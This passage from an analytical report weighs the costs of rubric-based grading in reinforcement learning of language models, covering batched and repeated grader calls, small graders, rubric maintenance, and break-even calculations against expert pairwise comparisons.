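Grading several criteria in one call may not save enough to justify the risk. Rao and Callison-Burch use separate calls by default because a grader that sees several criteria together can confuse them, or let a good impression on one raise its verdict on another. But implicit aggregation, in which the grader gives one overall score, also needs only one call per answer, and it trained better policies than explicit aggregation in experiments by Gunjal and colleagues. Developers who don't need a verdict on each criterion can therefore ask for an overall score and avoid most of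 the cost of generating separate verdicts.

Asking the same grader several times multiplies the price and may not improve accuracy. On a test with 100 chatbot conversations, Rao and Callison-Burch combined the verdicts of three or five calls to the same model. This raised the accuracy of Gemini 3 Flash by at most 1.1 percentage points and lowered that of GPT-5.4-nano by 2.0 to 4.1 points. They ran each setting only once, so the small differences may be noise, but the results give little reason to pay three times as much.

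### Small graders

A developer can also run a small grader on its own hardware. The best-documented example is the 1.7-billion-parameter grader described in the previous section, which reads its verdicts from a model's internal representation. Xie and colleagues paid about $2.43 for the 3,766 GPT-4o verdicts on which they trained the version used for reinforcement learning. They compared it with an 8-billion-parameter model that writes its verdicts out.

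| | Small grader (1.7B) | Written verdicts (8B) |
|---|---|---|
| Total grading time | 2.33 hours | 24.98 hours |
| Length of the whole run | 8 hours 52 minutes | 11 hours 12 minutes |
| Trained policy's rubric score | 0.643 | 0.594 |

The small grader needed less than a tenth of the grading time, but the whole run was only 21% shorter. This is because many grading calls run in parallel, and generating the policy's answers and updating its parameters still take time.

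The small grader is less accurate than the 8-billion-parameter version of the same design, with a macro-F1 of 0.835 on science answers compared with 0.864. Yet training with the larger grader produced a much worse policy, which scored only 0.506. Xie and colleagues suggest that the larger grader gave nearly full marks to too many answers, leaving GRPO few differences to learn from. Developers who choose a grader only by its accuracy on fixed answers could miss this problem.

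The comparison of policies is somewhat biased towards the small grader, because it was trained on GPT-4o's verdicts and GPT-4o also gave the final scores. The model that wrote out its verdicts was not trained this way. In a blind comparison, members of the research team preferred the new policy's answers to the untrained model's in 72 of 100 cases, so at least part of the improvement seems real. They did not compare the two trained policies blind.

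If specialists gave this method's 3,766 verdicts at one minute each, the work would take 63 hours and cost about $6,300 instead of $2.43. The expense may still be worthwhile if many answers share the same criteria. One dataset cited by Rao and Callison-Burch contains 1,240 students' answers to four chemistry questions, which people had marked on 27 criteria. A small, older language model trained on those marks was right 86.8% of the time, compared with 80.7% for Gemini 3 Flash with five marked examples in its prompt.

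### Keeping rubrics up to date

Public projects report how long it took to create their rubrics, but there seem to be no published figures for maintaining them. Maintenance time probably depends less on the number of rubrics than on how easily the developer can find the ones that need changing.

Suppose a new law affects 50 of 1,000 lease rubrics, and each takes an hour to revise, review and test again. The update takes about 50 hours if every rubric is labelled by jurisdiction and topic. Without labels, a lawyer also has to check all 1,000 rubrics to find the affected ones, which adds 50 hours at three minutes each. A broad collection would have to track rule changes in many jurisdictions. PRBench's prompts cover 114 countries and dependencies, and its US prompts cover 47 states and territories.

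Putting the correct answer into every factual criterion makes grading more reliable but the criteria more work to maintain. If the law on notice periods changes, "says that the notice period is two months" becomes wrong, while "gives the correct notice period" still holds. One solution is to store the notice period once and insert it into every criterion that uses it, so that a single edit corrects them all.

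Revising the rubrics doesn't correct a policy that has already learned the old rule. The developer has to retrain it or give it the current rule whenever it answers. If the developer replaces the grader, repeating the three-minute test on all 19,000 criteria in the earlier example would cost another $95,000, so testing a random sample is more realistic.

### When a rubric pays for itself

Experts could instead compare the policy's answers directly. If a developer uses each comparison only once, new answers need new comparisons, while a rubric can score any number of answers to the same prompt. Let R be the cost of the rubric, c the cost of one expert comparison and g the cost of grading one answer. A comparison covers two answers, so the rubric becomes cheaper after

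n = R / (c − 2g)

comparisons. If a comparison takes ten minutes, c is $16.67. With 20 criteria at GPT-4.1-mini's price, g is about 1.2 cents. A $500 rubric therefore costs as much as 30 comparisons, which cover 60 answers.

With 16 answers per prompt, comparing each answer once takes eight comparisons in every pass. The break-even point then depends mainly on how many prompts the rubric fits and how often an expert has to revise it:

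| Rubric | First becomes cheaper in |
|---|---|
| Fits one prompt | Pass 4 |
| Fits six prompts | Pass 1 |
| Fits six prompts but costs twice as much to write | Pass 2 |
| Fits one prompt and needs an hour's revision before each later pass | Pass 13 |
| Fits one prompt; a model drafts it and an expert checks it for half an hour | Pass 1 |

Frequent revision can remove a rubric's cost advantage. Eight comparisons cost $133, so a single-prompt rubric never becomes cheaper than comparisons if an expert spends more than 80 minutes revising it before each pass. A shared rubric spreads the revision cost over several prompts. Methods such as OnlineRubrics avoid most of that cost by having a language model write the new criteria, but the developer then depends on that model's judgement.

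The result also depends on how much detail the developer wants from the comparisons. Comparing each answer once shows only which answer in each pair is better. A full ranking of 16 answers can require at least 45 comparisons, which would cost $750 and make the rubric cheaper in the first pass.

Developers normally use comparisons to train a reward model, however, which can also score any number of new answers. The $500,000 for 1,000 expert rubrics would pay for 30,000 comparisons, which might be enough to train a useful reward model for one field. Nobody seems to have compared the two approaches at equal cost in medicine, law or finance. The break-even calculation shows that rubrics are cheaper than having experts judge every new answer, but not that they are the best use of the experts' time.

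### Whether a few expert rubrics can replace many generated ones

Mehta and colleagues at Surge AI, which sells expert data, argue that a small number of expert rubrics can replace a large generated set, which would make expert rubrics easier to afford. They rely partly on the AdvancedIF comparison described in the previous section, in which about 900 prompts with expert rubrics brought a larger gain than another project's generated rubrics.

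The larger gain from expert rubrics is interesting because the other project had an advantage: its training data closely matched AdvancedIF. But the gap is only 1.7 points, and Mehta and colleagues call the comparison "suggestive rather than controlled". They also don't say how many generated rubrics the other project used, a number needed to support a claim about efficiency.

They also cite RubricBench, where adding generated rubrics brought diminishing returns while adding human rubrics kept helping. But RubricBench added rubrics for the same pair of answers. In training, a developer would usually spend the extra money on rubrics for new prompts, which add variety as well as criteria.

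The closest controlled evidence is less favourable to the claim. In the HealthBench experiment by Gunjal and colleagues, an expert rubric was about as useful as one generated from a reference answer. The researchers did not test whether more prompts could have made up for missing reference answers.

If a model can write a rubric for 5 cents, a prompt with a generated rubric costs about 64 cents, including grading in the larger run above. A prompt with an expert rubric costs just over $500, so it must be as useful as nearly 800 prompts with generated rubrics to justify its price. If producing the policy's answers and updating the policy cost another dollar per prompt, the ratio falls to about 300. Expert rubrics are easier to justify in a field with few realistic prompts, where a developer can't simply generate rubrics for thousands more.

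A fair test would be to train copies of one model on 100, 300 and 900 expert rubrics, and other copies on generated rubrics for the same prompts and several thousand more. Independent specialists would then compare the answers. Surge AI is well placed to begin because it already has 1,000 training prompts with expert rubrics. Generating rubrics for the same prompts would cost $50, at 5 cents each.
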